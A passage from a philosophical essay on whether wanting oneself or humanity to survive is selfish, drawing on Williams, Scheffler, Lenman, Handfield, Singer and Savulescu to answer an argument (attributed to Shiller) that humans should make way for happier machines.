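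A determined egoist might object that the mother loves only herself in her children. May finds this objection in the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who imagines an opponent claiming that children resemble us in body and mind and that "we only love our own likeness in them". May replies that if people really blurred the boundary between themselves and others, their behaviour would show it, but a mother doesn't take the medicine herself when her son has a fever.

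Broad's analysis also fits many people who want humanity to survive. If someone would care much less about humans had she been born a Martian, her concern is self-referential, and critics may ask whether belonging to the same species is a good enough reason for it. She can still want humans to flourish for their own sake, as the mother wants her children to.

### What people want to live for

In "Egoism and Altruism" (1973), Williams distinguishes I-desires, whose content refers to the person who has them, from non-I desires, whose content does not. A man who wants to rescue a drowning child himself has an I-desire, but if he wants the child to be safe, whoever rescues her, he has a non-I desire. A madman who wants chimpanzees to have a tea party also has a non-I desire, which he could arrange to have fulfilled in his will and never see.

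The wish to go on living is an I-desire, but I-desires vary in how self-interested they are. The would-be rescuer may be vain and resent anyone who reaches the child before him. A father who wants to be there to bring up his daughter also has an I-desire, but may have it mainly for her sake.

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Williams argues that a desire can give people a reason to stay alive if it does not depend on the assumption that they will be alive. He calls such desires categorical. Many desires do depend on that assumption. I want a warm coat next winter if I am still around, but the prospect of the coat gives me no reason to make sure that I am. By contrast, a woman who wants to finish a history of her town does not want this only if she happens to live long enough. If nobody else can write it, she has a reason to stay alive.

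The title refers to Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir of life and is 342 years old, though she has in effect been 42 for three centuries. She no longer wants anything very much, everything bores her, and she eventually refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Williams uses her case to argue that immortality would be intolerable. One can doubt that and still accept his explanation that her life has gone wrong because she has outlived her categorical desires.

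Butler makes a similar point about happiness. He thought that self-love is useless without other desires, and Williams thinks that people have a reason to go on living largely because they want other things, often things other than their own welfare. A surgeon with terminal cancer might accept a treatment that makes her miserable because it gives her four more months to train her replacement. A political prisoner might struggle to survive another winter so that he can testify against his guards. Both want to live even though the extra months may be worse for them than an earlier death.

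This is easy to miss when we look at people from the outside. T. M. Scanlon, whom Moran discusses, points out that focusing on a person's well-being makes all her aims look self-interested. If we ask how well the surgeon's life went, we may count a well-trained successor as one of the good things in it. But when she thought about her successor, she was thinking about future patients, not about how well her life was going.

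Williams's account covers two kinds of case less well. The woman of ninety who leaves her savings to the asteroid fund wants humanity to continue whether or not she is there, so her desire is categorical too. But the fund can do its work without her, so the desire gives her little reason to live longer. Other people cling to life when they can't name anything they want it for. They seem to have only the plain desire for self-preservation at the head of Broad's list. Their wish is about themselves, but so is the wish to sleep, and we don't usually criticise people for either.

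### When one may put one's own survival first

Self-interested wishes become morally difficult when satisfying them burdens other people. Ethical egoists and strict impartialists take opposite views on how much of a burden is too much, and Samuel Scheffler offered a position between them in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982).

Scheffler holds that a person may always do what is best from an impartial point of view but does not always have to. She has what he calls an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give her own interests and projects more weight than an impartial observer would, up to a limit. In a simplified form, let *C* be what a sacrifice would cost her, *G* what others would gain from it, and *M* a fixed number greater than one. She may decline the sacrifice if

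*M* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose that *M* is 5 and that we measure losses and gains in years of good life. A man with forty years ahead of him could save some strangers, who would each gain forty years, but only by dying. His loss, multiplied by *M*, comes to 200. He may therefore decline to save two strangers, who would gain 80 years in total, but not six, who would gain 240.

Scheffler grants people the prerogative because they do not experience their lives from an impartial point of view. They care about their own commitments out of proportion to how much those commitments matter in the world as a whole. This reason covers projects as well as comforts, so the father who wants to bring up his daughter can appeal to the prerogative too.

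One objection is that any value of *M* looks arbitrary. Why should the man have to die for six people but not for four? Defenders can reply that many moral limits are vague. There is no exact age at which a child becomes old enough to stay home alone, but three is too young and seventeen is old enough.

A single factor for every kind of sacrifice is harder to defend. Suppose we think nobody has to die even to save a hundred strangers, and therefore set *M* at 110. If losing a finger is a fiftieth as bad as losing one's life, the same factor allows a person to keep a finger while two strangers die, since 110 divided by 50 is 2.2. Many people would accept the first permission, but few would accept the second. If there is a prerogative, its size probably depends on what the person who has it stands to lose.

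Shelly Kagan raised a different objection, that the formula does not distinguish killing people from failing to save them. With *M* at 5, the man may let two strangers die in order to live. But if he needs a heart and a liver, and these two strangers have them, the numbers are the same, so he may apparently kill them for their organs. Limiting the prerogative to refusing help would avoid this, but it assumes that harming people is worse than allowing them to be harmed. Scheffler had argued in the same book that rules against harming are difficult to justify when breaking one would prevent more harm. Shiller also doubts that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so he could not easily use this remedy either. Most people accept the distinction, and they can say that a passenger may keep his seat in a lifeboat but may not throw somebody else out to get one.

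An ethical egoist doesn't need a prerogative. If surviving is best for her, she morally ought to survive, and the strangers' deaths matter only if they affect her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on egoism notes that she loses her reasons to cooperate with people when they can neither return favours nor punish betrayals. Later cooperation also can't repay someone for losing her life, so an egoist cannot recommend that the soldier throw himself on the grenade. However, an egoist ought to die if the rest of her life would be bad for her.

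A strict impartialist sets *M* at 1. Broad calls this position Neutralism, and it implies that the man ought to die for the two strangers, since 80 years is more than 40. Most people think this demands too much. Broad suggests that a neutralist could explain their reaction by saying that the societies that flourished were those in which people gave some preference to themselves and those close to them, so that preference would come to seem right even if Neutralism were true. As Broad says, this explanation shows only that common sense is not a conclusive objection to Neutralism, and gives us no positive reason to believe the theory.

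The strict impartialist does not condemn the wish to live, though. She counts the patient's life for as much as anybody else's, so she will be glad for the patient to have the chemotherapy if it deprives nobody else of treatment. If someone plans to kill the patient, she counts that death as fully as any other. But she denies that people may give their own lives extra weight.

Shiller asks living people to make a sacrifice that he considers comparatively small, for benefits that he expects to grow with every generation of happy machines. If he is right about both, the gain will eventually exceed the sacrifice multiplied by any fixed *M*, and Scheffler's prerogative will not allow us to decline. But even when a person ought to make a sacrifice, it doesn't follow that others may force her to make it. Perhaps the man ought to die for the six strangers, but few people think that the six may kill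 him. So the limits of the prerogative don't justify machines, or their makers, in killing people to make room for better lives.

### Four people who want someone to survive

A patient with a treatable cancer wants to live. Her wish is self-interested if it comes from enjoying her life, but largely not if she mainly wants to finish training her successor. She isn't selfish in either case unless she takes something others have a better claim to, for example by bribing a surgeon to move her up a transplant list. She can also want to live without being an egoist of any kind, since she can still think the next patient's life matters as much as hers.

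A mother wants her children to outlive her. Her desire is self-referential, since it is so strong only because the children are hers. But it isn't self-interested, since she will be dead when most of what she wants comes about. She could still act wrongly by giving her own child another child's place in a lifeboat, but her fault would be excessive partiality, not egoism. A psychological egoist would have to say that she loves her own likeness, or wants the comfort of believing that her children will be safe. But a lie would give her the same comfort, so if she would choose an unpleasant warning that could save them over a pleasant lie, she isn't after comfort.

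The third person is dying, has no children and wants humanity to continue. He may have a self-interested motive, perhaps a hope that people will still read his poems, which would belong with the desires for notice and respect on Broad's list. Without such a hope, he gains nothing from humanity's survival after his death if self-interest includes only self-regarding desires. If he leaves his money to prevent pandemics, he is not selfish, and he would have difficulty justifying the gift if he were an ethical egoist. A critic could still accuse him of partiality towards his own species, which is different from egoism.

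The fourth would kill everybody else to survive. The charge of selfishness fits him, because he gives his own life more weight than eight billion others. Scheffler's formula could permit this only if *M* were in the billions and the prerogative covered killing as well as refusing to help. The killer need not believe in egoism, since he might act in a panic and know that he was doing wrong. But if he thought his own survival justified the killing, he would need something very close to ethical egoism. An ethical egoist would have to agree with him, so long as life alone on an empty planet was better for the killer than death. People who object to machines killing everyone are in the position of his victims, who also want to live but are not asking anybody else to die for it.

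## How living people's projects depend on humanity continuing

The dying man who leaves his money to prevent pandemics has a stake in humanity's survival while he is alive, even though he gains nothing from it once he is dead. If he has spent his last winters cataloguing the mosses of his county, he has probably assumed that somebody would use the catalogue. If he learned that nobody would be alive to use it, he might wonder why he had bothered. Several philosophers think that much of what people do rests on similar assumptions, and that this gives the living a reason to care what happens after they die.

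### Lenman on wanting successors

Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the stars will burn out. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that from an impersonal standpoint, one that favours no particular people or period, it makes no clear difference whether this happens sooner or later. Some generation has to be the last, and somebody will suffer whatever misfortune that involves whenever the end comes. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds this argument convincing.

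In a passage quoted in Toby Handfield's *A good exit*, Lenman argues that humanity would not have died young if it ended next century, because a species has no normal lifespan to fall short of. He sees the present as humanity's childhood or its old age depending on how long humans last. Handfield compares two imaginary histories of the species, one in which a population the size of New York's lasts a short time and one in which a population the size of Swindon's lasts much longer. Each life in one history has an equally good counterpart in the other, and Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history. Others may feel that an early end would leave important business undone, an idea of Jonathan Bennett's that *Unfinished Business* develops.

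Handfield's comparison holds the number of lives fixed. But a longer history usually contains more lives, and anyone who thinks additional good lives make the world better will prefer it for that reason.

Shiller cites Lenman for the impersonal claim, but Lenman also thinks that each generation has good reasons of its own, which he calls generation-centred, to want the end to come later. People want successors who will think about them and their work. Lenman compares a generation that learns it will be the last with people who planned to have children and discover that they can't. These people can regret not bringing up a child without thinking that the world has too few babies. In the same way, the last generation could regret that nobody would finish its cathedrals or correct its dictionaries without thinking that human history had been too short.

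Wanting children does not justify having them no matter what, and Lenman thinks the same is true of wanting successors. The ordinary risks of human life are no reason to stop having children, but it would be wrong to bring many people into the world knowing that they would suffer badly.

### Scheffler's two disasters

Samuel Scheffler, who devised the agent-centred prerogative, developed a similar idea in his lectures *The Afterlife* (Scheffler 2012), later published as *Death and the Afterlife*. He does not believe that people survive their own deaths, and uses "collective afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one has died. He argues that we depend on it more than we realise.

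Suppose you knew that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks most people would be dismayed, partly because everyone they loved who was still alive would die suddenly. He thinks few would be indifferent on the grounds that they wouldn't live to see it, and few would decide whether to welcome the asteroid by adding up the joys and miseries it would prevent.

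The news would also make many activities seem less worthwhile. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and even one found tomorrow would then help patients only for a short time. Cancer researchers now work cheerfully towards results they don't expect to live to see, but the prospect of everybody else's death would make the work seem pointless. One could object that this shows only that it is irrational to pursue a goal that can't be achieved. Scheffler agrees that it is irrational, but he is more interested in the fact that people adopt goals that can succeed only after they are dead.

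Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992) to separate this reaction from grief for particular people. In the novel, nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will end when the youngest people die. Suicide increases, and most of the survivors become listless and depressed. The British government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex. The narrator, an Oxford don, keeps trying to enjoy books, wine and nature, but rarely succeeds.

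Scheffler's *afterlife conjecture* is that people who knew humanity would soon die out would lose confidence in the value of many activities, stop seeing reasons to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. Medical researchers would lose their goals, novelists would lose their future readers, and people who keep up a tradition would have nobody to pass it on to. He is less sure that sex and good meals would lose their value, though he suggests that even these may depend on our thinking of a human life as part of a chain of generations. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably still matter a good deal.

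He says that James's speculations have no special authority and assumes the conjecture is true because it seems plausible to him. The story can be read in other ways. Hiller (2023) notes in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that society in the novel breaks down partly because people hoard goods for an old age in which nobody younger will look after them. In Alfonso Cuarón's film of the book, the fighting continues even after a child is born.

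The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, whose comments appear in Scheffler's book, doubt that the loss would spread so far. Wolf thinks people could still find value in their lives, and Frankfurt thinks an artist could take great satisfaction in a painting or a string quartet that nobody would be around to admire for long. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler answers by imagining Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after his death. Frankfurt might still believe that philosophy was valuable but not bother to write any. But as Altshuler recognises, the example shows at most that writers need readers, who could be their contemporaries. The last generation could still play one another's quartets, so the conjecture is more convincing for cancer research than for music.

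### Whether the concern is egoistic

Scheffler thinks the conjecture reveals a limit of our egoism. Everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. In James's novel, everyone alive will also die at about the usual age, and the only difference is that no new people will replace them. Her characters regard this as a catastrophe, and Scheffler thinks we would too. He infers that, in some respects, the existence of people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival and the survival of those we love.

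Scheffler accepts that the last people's distress would be partly selfish, since they would have nobody to feed or nurse them in old age. But he finds it incredible that they would face the end of humanity calmly if they could rely on well-programmed robots to look after them. He also considers whether James's characters are merely disappointed, because they grew up expecting humanity to continue, while we have always known that we would die. He replies that people who grew up knowing that they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start.

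Wolf and Frankfurt objected to Scheffler's talk of egoism. Mark Johnston, reviewing the book for Boston Review, takes their side. He argues that if the end of humanity would take the value out of my life, I have a self-regarding reason to hope that humanity continues. Johann Frick also calls these reasons "self-regarding". Scheffler replied that the word "egoism" doesn't matter much. It matters more if people who want humanity to survive are being accused of selfishness.

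Suppose a woman is breeding blight-resistant chestnut trees that will take a century to reach their full height. If she learned that nobody would be alive in a century, she would lose heart, and her life would go worse. So she has a self-interested reason to hope that humanity continues. But the news would upset her because she already wants other people to have the trees. As in Butler's argument about happiness, the benefit to her depends on her wanting something other than that benefit. A father whose life would fall apart if his son died also has a self-interested reason to keep the boy safe, but we wouldn't conclude that he loves his son for that reason.

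Scheffler describes a choice that helps separate the two motives, though he uses it for a different purpose. An all-powerful being offers either to restore humanity's future or to give people a drug that makes them falsely believe humanity has one. Scheffler expects we would prefer the real future. Like the mother who would choose an unpleasant warning over a pleasant lie, people who prefer it must care about more than their own state of mind.

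Even so, some of them may care mainly about themselves. A novelist who wants to be famous in 2300 would also refuse the drug, because he wants real readers, not the illusion of them. Broad would count his motive as egoistic, but not the tree breeder's, unless she mainly wants a variety of chestnut named after her. Humanity's survival may benefit both of them, if a meaningful life is part of a person's welfare, but the tree breeder is an egoist only if she wants people to survive for the sake of that benefit.

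Scheffler is therefore right that someone can depend on the future of humanity without being egoistic. But as his critics point out, "protect humanity, or your own life will lose its point" still appeals to self-interest, even when the listener is not an egoist. It also leaves out what the future would be like for the people living in it, which most people would mention first.

### Whether strangers matter more to us than survival

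Hiller mainly objects to Scheffler's claim that future strangers matter *more* to us. The characters in *The Children of Men* will die at the usual age and have no successors. Because they face both losses together, we can't tell from their despair which loss is worse.

Hiller compares them with a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. If she loses the apples, she can manage on the oranges, but if she then loses the oranges too, she dies. This doesn't show that the oranges were more valuable, since the same reasoning would favour the apples if she had lost the oranges first. Hiller values both fruits together at 110, the oranges alone at 100 and no fruit at 0. These figures are consistent with the apples alone also being worth 100.

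We are like the traveller after she has lost the apples, because we have never expected to live indefinitely. To learn whether we value our own survival more than having successors, we would have to compare our world with one in which everybody now alive lived for as long as humanity would have lasted but had no successors. Hiller suspects that many people, if not most, would choose to live on, though he thinks social scientists should find out.

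Johnston proposes a different comparison, in which everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in sixty minutes. You can save them, but then a doomsday device will wipe out humanity once they have all died natural deaths. He notes that future people would vastly outnumber your friends, so you might choose the future out of mild benevolence towards many strangers. To correct for this, he changes the case so that your loved ones are a tribe making up half the human race, and the rest of humanity will last only about seven more generations if the tribe dies. He admits that he doesn't know what he would choose.

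Altshuler thinks that Scheffler compares the shock of learning that humanity will end with our reaction to our own deaths, which we have long known about. A closer comparison would be with immortals who suddenly learn that they will die. They might have planned to sail around the universe or record the death of every star, and these plans would be ruined. Our own plans survive the thought of death because we made them knowing that we would die. A scientist who could live for ten thousand years might try to cure cancer by herself, but one who will retire at seventy joins a search that others can finish. Altshuler concludes that we have no fair basis for saying that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

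Scheffler can retreat to his qualification that strangers matter more only in certain "functional and motivational respects". The thought of humanity's end might damage our confidence more than the thought of our own deaths. But this would not show that we value humanity more than ourselves or our friends. Johnston points out that nothing we care about could exist without the Big Bang, and we don't therefore care about it more than about our families. Scheffler anticipates a similar objection about oxygen. He replies that humanity's survival also matters to us in its own right, and that its end would strike us as a reason to lose interest in our projects, not merely cause us to lose interest. This distinguishes humanity from oxygen and the Big Bang, but still doesn't show that it matters more to us than our friends do.

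Scheffler's more modest conclusion, that our egoism has limits, is easier to defend. Hiller doubts even this, suggesting that perhaps we value others only because we know our own lives are short, and would value ourselves much more if we could live indefinitely. But even if immortality would make us care less about others, our concern for them now can still be genuine.

Altshuler also suggests that concern for the collective afterlife is largely a wish for personal survival. We try to leave traces that express who we are, such as children, paintings or arguments. He draws on Derek Parfit, who held that a person's survival consists only of connections between experiences, and that some of the weaker connections outlast death. For example, if a friend follows my advice after I have died, something I thought still has an effect. On this view, a dead poet survives a little when people read the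 poet's work. Altshuler adds that even if Parfit was wrong about survival, the wish for it could still explain why we want a future audience.

This may be true of the dying man if he hopes that people will read his poems. It is a less natural account of someone who gives anonymously to pandemic research and would be content to be forgotten. Altshuler allows that people may have other reasons to value the future of humanity, and the stronger those reasons are, the less his explanation supports a charge of egoism.

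### How far ahead the concern reaches

Scheffler sometimes suggests that unless humanity has a future, the idea of things mattering would be insecure. Johnston doubts that just any future would be enough. If our descendants were Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or docile food for aliens, he would feel at least as demoralised as if there were no descendants at all. So it seems the future must contain people whose lives have value.

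Suppose that nobody's life has value unless people with valuable lives come afterwards. Humanity will end, and the last generation's lives will lack value because it has no successors. The generation before them will then have no successors with valuable lives, so its members' lives will lack value too, and the same reasoning goes back to the first humans, so no life has any value. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which early investors receive the money that later investors put in, so everyone can be paid only if new investors keep arriving forever.

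Johnston thinks that eating, dancing, conversation, making love and helping others in distress are worthwhile whether or not humanity continues. He also thinks that even the last people could be grateful for the good that human lives had contained.

Scheffler denies that we need humanity to last forever. He discusses the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe will break apart in billions of years. The boy is funny because most of us don't react like this. According to Scheffler, we want humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long period after our deaths, and we don't really know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters. This may explain why few people share the boy's despair, but it doesn't answer Johnston. The last generation would not have even a short future, and his argument would still work backwards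 from them to us.

Scheffler's own exceptions provide a better answer. If friendship and relief from pain keep their importance at the end, the last people's lives still have some value. The generation before them then has successors with valuable lives, so the first step of Johnston's argument fails. But to give this answer, Scheffler must drop the suggestion that nothing would securely matter without a future, and say instead that many things would matter less.

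A concern for humanity's survival that does not require an endless future may not extend very far into the future. Johnston observes that a few more generations might be enough to support a person's projects, so that person would have no self-regarding reason to prevent terrible global warming after that. Frick similarly objects that this kind of concern fades over centuries. One could reply that each generation will care about the next few, and that these overlapping concerns will always protect humanity. This reply might work for an asteroid that people discover twenty years before it arrives, but not for a buried poison that will leak in a thousand years and that only the people burying it can make safe.

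Thaddeus Metz offers a rival explanation, that people care about the future of humanity because they are attached to it and not because they contribute to it. A retired bus driver who fishes, watches football and has no project that anyone will need to finish might still be horrified to hear that the last baby had been born. Scheffler can say that humanity matters to the driver in its own right, but then the driver's projects don't explain his horror. Metz's explanation covers him more easily. However, Shiller thinks attachment also lies behind people's reluctance to accept replacement, so a critic will want to know whether the attachment is reasonable.

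Hope for a human future may not depend on any single account of that hope. Cholbi argues that we have reason to hope for the collective afterlife even if we don't share Scheffler's outlook on value, and criticises Lenman's generation-centred view on the same grounds.

### Handfield on the last generations

Handfield accepts that the end of humanity would deprive people of something by cutting their projects short, but not equally. If people stopped studying philosophy soon after his death, his projects would suffer far more than Plato's. He concludes that the strongest reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, which depend on particular people's attachments and projects and apply mainly to the last few generations. An impartial observer would also wish those generations well, but people alive at the time would feel the loss most strongly as their own.

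He sets out the idea in a simple model. If there are *n* generations in total, the wellbeing of generation *i* is

*wᵢ*(*n*) = *pᵢ* + *sᵢ*(*n*).

Here *p* stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s* for shared goods, which it gets when later generations carry on what it began. A generation can therefore benefit itself by having successors. If its private goods come to 20 and successors would add 10 in shared goods, its wellbeing will be 30 if it has children and 20 if it doesn't. But suppose these children would live in such heat and hunger that their own wellbeing would be –50. Their parents would still have a partial reason to create them, namely their own gain of 10, although it would be better from an impartial point of view if the children never existed.

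Handfield thinks that this conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and if people move to other planets, they will sooner or later run out of stars. A few terrible centuries would not be reason enough to end the species, because later generations might recover and flourish. Ending it would be justified only if every later generation could expect a wretched life. If creating people in such conditions harms them, Handfield adds, it may be wrong to continue. He fears that those who must decide will be slow to recognise this because they will badly want successors.

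Shiller's accusation of selfishness would fit those people better than it fits anyone now. Parents who knowingly brought children into misery so that somebody would read their books would deserve it. But Handfield's impartial reason for ending humanity is that human lives would be very bad, while Shiller's is that other lives could be better. So a person could agree with Handfield about the last days of a dying planet and still see no reason for humans today to make way for other beings.

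Handfield also describes the opposite conflict, in which the next generation would flourish but destroy everything its predecessors cared about. They might prefer that it never exist, even though its existence would be better from an impartial point of view. He thinks this conflict is less likely because human cultures rarely change so sharply from one generation to the next. Machines, however, could have excellent lives and no interest in anything humans had started.

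### Whether machines could carry on human projects

Handfield says in a note that we can benefit from what our successors do even if they don't belong to our biological species, but there must be some cultural continuity between their achievements and ours. We would gain nothing if aliens in a remote part of the universe happened to make the discoveries we had hoped our descendants would make. But machines that had learned mathematics from us and went on to prove our conjectures would be continuing our work.

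Not every project could continue in this way. Machines do not get cancer, so a cure would be useless to them. But they could edit the moss catalogue, and perhaps become the future readers that the student of *Ulysses* hopes for. Human successors would sometimes be worse than machines at continuing our projects. *‘Humanity’* retells a case of Frick's in which humans continue to exist, but each generation starts from scratch with no knowledge of the ones before it, and so could not finish anything we had begun.

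Lenman's account also allows for machine successors. If people want successors who will think about them and their work, machines might do that. Similarly, an infertile couple may come to love an adopted child as much as any other, though they may also still grieve for the child they had planned to have.

Scheffler is more doubtful. In a note, he imagines a new species of nonhuman persons appearing just as humans die out. He says they might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but he doubts we would find this as good as human survival. We want human beings to survive even though we know their values will change in ways we wouldn't always welcome, so shared values can't be all we care about. He also thinks people want to feel they would still have a place in the world after their deaths, as if they had just had to leave a party early,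 and he doubts a new species could give them that feeling. He regards this as an empirical question that is very hard to answer. Machines that had developed among people and learned from their books might seem less foreign than the species he imagines.

These accounts also matter for judging how much Shiller is asking people to give up. The comfortable last humans he imagines would be in much the same position as Scheffler's last generation with its robot carers. If the afterlife conjecture is true, many of the things they did would no longer seem worth doing, even in comfort. Machines might prevent much of this loss if they took up these people's projects, but not if they were happy and had no use for them.

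Even a severe loss would fall on only a few generations, though, while the benefits Shiller expects would keep growing. People who oppose him because their projects would be left unfinished have a real complaint, but they would have to explain why it should outweigh such large benefits to others.

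## Loyalty to the human species

The retired bus driver has no unfinished work for later generations to complete, yet he is horrified to hear that the last baby has been born. He may simply be loyal to human beings, as other people are loyal to a village or a regiment. Larry Page would probably call him a speciesist. Bernard Williams thought such loyalty was neither a prejudice nor a mistake, and he defended it in his 2002 lecture *The Human Prejudice*.

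### Williams on the human point of view

Williams begins with the Renaissance and the Reformation, when almost everyone assumed that human beings had a definite measure of importance in the scheme of things. Some thought they were very important, and even Martin Luther, who thought humans were wretched and fallen, believed that their fate mattered enormously to God. In Williams's view, modern people who conclude from the size of the universe that humanity is insignificant still hold the old assumption and have only lowered their estimate of our importance. If there is no cosmic point of view, humans can be neither important nor insignificant from it.

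Humans can then be important only from some particular point of view, and ours is the human one. When we put human beings first, we can mean only that they matter more to us than other creatures do, not that they matter more absolutely.

A critic may reply that white racists also cared more about white people, and that a preference without a reason is only a prejudice. Williams answers that "it's a human being" is already a reason. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are or what they plan to do with their lives.

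Williams thinks that racism and sexism have worked differently from favouring humans. Few racists or sexists thought that "he's black" or "she's a woman" was reason enough. They either gave no reason for discriminating or, when they had to justify it, claimed that black people or women were weaker in intellect or morals. These claims were false and helped to sustain the discrimination. People who favour humans don't usually rely on such a further claim. They could mention language and culture, but Williams doubts that this would help, because anyone who ranks literature above the wonderful variety of insects is already judging as a human being.

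Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove his case, because favouring humans might be a prejudice so deep that we can't even invent excuses for it. He adds that a man who thinks the only question about women is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, since women can speak for themselves. With animals this is the only possible question, because they can't argue back. But machines might be able to, so this second difference gives little support for favouring humans over machines.

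Williams also attacks the standard utilitarians use to judge our sympathies biased. Some of them imagine an ideal observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally. Williams thinks this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide his actions would destroy the planet if he could. We have good reason to extend our sympathy to animals, but he thinks we do so as human beings, not because a standard from outside human life requires it.

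### The benevolent aliens

Williams then imagines visitors from another planet. If they wanted to eat us, he says, it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that when a tiger attacks him, he defends "not my right, but myself".

A harder case is that of aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to destruction, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. In an extreme version, they conclude that it would be best to remove us altogether.

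Some people would collaborate with the aliens on principle, and others would resist under a slogan like "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to a minority whose culture a larger group wants to absorb. They appeal to loyalty, and he thinks we understand this appeal because we already have the idea of loyalty to our species. We rarely have to spell it out because no other creature on earth can make such an appeal to its own species. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?", as Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) recounts.

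He does not think loyalty is always good, and he recognises that people often lie, coerce and commit violence in its name. A loyal human could also decide that the aliens were right about some things, as a patriot may welcome a foreign law that is better than her own country's.

### Singer and the side that does what is right

Peter Singer, a utilitarian and a leading critic of speciesism, directly answered Williams's question: "I'm on the side that does what is right" (quoted in Grau, 2016, *A Sensible Speciesism?*). Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever conclude that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that really were so, he thinks we should reject our tribal instincts and accept the verdict.

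Shiller's proposal would not meet this condition, since humans who refuse to make way for happy machines might only be preventing some additional happiness, not causing much greater injustice and misery. Singer's other commitments could still lead him to accept the proposal, however, because he counts happiness as well as suffering. For the same reason, he objects that Williams's ideal observer is unfair to utilitarians like him. An observer who also took on everyone's pleasures would want to destroy the planet only if life were mostly dreadful.

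In his answer, Singer assumes that we can work out what is right before we consider loyalty. But a mother who pulls her own child out of a river first usually thinks that this is the right thing for her to do, not that she is putting loyalty above morality. The resisters could think the same about defending humanity. Singer would then have to do more than call loyalty to a species tribal. He would have to show that, unlike the mother's loyalty to her child, it has no part in making an act right.

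### Savulescu and what we might owe the gods

Julian Savulescu argues that the contrast between species loyalty and racism is a historical accident. Racists could drop their false claims about intelligence and treat "he's white" as a basic reason, just as Williams treats "he's human". This would not make their racism any better. That seems right, so a defender of species loyalty needs another way to distinguish it from racism.

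Savulescu thinks that what matters is being a person, which means having capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. He changes Williams's example so that the humans in the burning building are permanently unconscious. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) find it much less plausible that we would then send all the help we could. They add that if a permanently unconscious human were in one room and a kind, intelligent extraterrestrial in another, we ought to save the extraterrestrial. Williams's example may therefore persuade us only because we assume that the people in the building are conscious.

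Savulescu also finds species membership arbitrary, since it depends on genes or on who can breed with whom. He doubts that we would care much if we discovered that half our neighbours were made of silicon. He doesn't think he needs a cosmic point of view to say this. He holds that pain is bad and that its badness gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. If reasons depended on what we cared about, he says, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them.

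In his chapter on Williams, he asks what we owe "the gods", meaning beings whose minds are far superior to ours. He is inclined to think that moral status comes in degrees, so that smarter beings have a stronger right to live. He concludes that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

If a being with a stronger claim to live were already in the burning building, perhaps we ought to save it before a human. But it doesn't follow that we should create such beings, since a being that never exists has no claim that we could fail to meet. Someone who worries about owing them more than she can give could avoid the obligation by not creating any. To show that we should create them, Savulescu would need something like Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle.

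Savulescu does allow us to fight aliens who would kill us to make a better world, but on grounds of self-interest. A soldier may have a duty to die for his country and still have most reason to desert, and Savulescu thinks our position might be similar. On his account, the resisters may be acting from self-interest and against morality, which is close to what Shiller says about people who fear replacement. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally justified. Self-interest also gives the ninety-year-old woman no reason to oppose an alien plan that will start in a hundred years.

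### McMahan on helping and harming

Jeff McMahan, who wrote his doctorate under Williams, recalls in *Bernard Williams* that the lecture disappointed him. He supposes for the sake of argument that belonging to the same species is a significant relationship. It might then give us a stronger reason to help or protect human beings, but it would not weaken our reasons against harming those who aren't human. A parent has a much stronger reason to protect their own child than to protect a stranger, but their reason not to kill the stranger is just as strong as it would be if the stranger were their child.

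McMahan directs this argument at people who eat meat, whom he thinks Williams is defending, but it also applies to machines. Loyalty might permit humans to keep resources they could have used to create happy machines, but it would not permit them to torture or destroy conscious machines that already existed.

His second objection is that some relationships justify much less partiality than others. Being someone's parent justifies a great deal, but being her fellow citizen gives me hardly any extra reason to help her as an individual. He counts belonging to the same species, like belonging to the same race, among the relationships that justify little partiality.

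This may be true of how we should treat individuals, but people can be loyal to a group in other ways. A Welsh speaker might do no more for a stranger who spoke Welsh than for one who didn't, and still give up every weekend for thirty years to keep the language from dying out. Similarly, the bus driver might treat a human and an intelligent alien alike if he met them on the road, and still care a great deal about whether humanity survived.

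### What Grau and Diamond can answer

Christopher Grau defends Williams and thinks that being human can matter morally, though he does not try to say how much. He also finds the moral arguments for vegetarianism compelling, so his defence is not meant to excuse cruelty.

Grau has a good answer to the charge that species membership is arbitrary. He relies on the everyday idea of a human being, which people had long before they knew about chromosomes. He thinks that if half our neighbours turned out to be made of silicon, we would still regard them as human in this sense. But this makes it harder to use species loyalty as an argument against all machines. If silicon neighbours can be human because of the life they share with us, a machine that had grown up in a family, and joked and grieved with them, might be human too.

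Grau points out that Williams thought people's reasons could come from what they might come to care about by thinking and imagining, as well as from the desires they already have. If Savulescu is right that some reasons don't depend on what people care about, a reason to care about humanity could be one of them.

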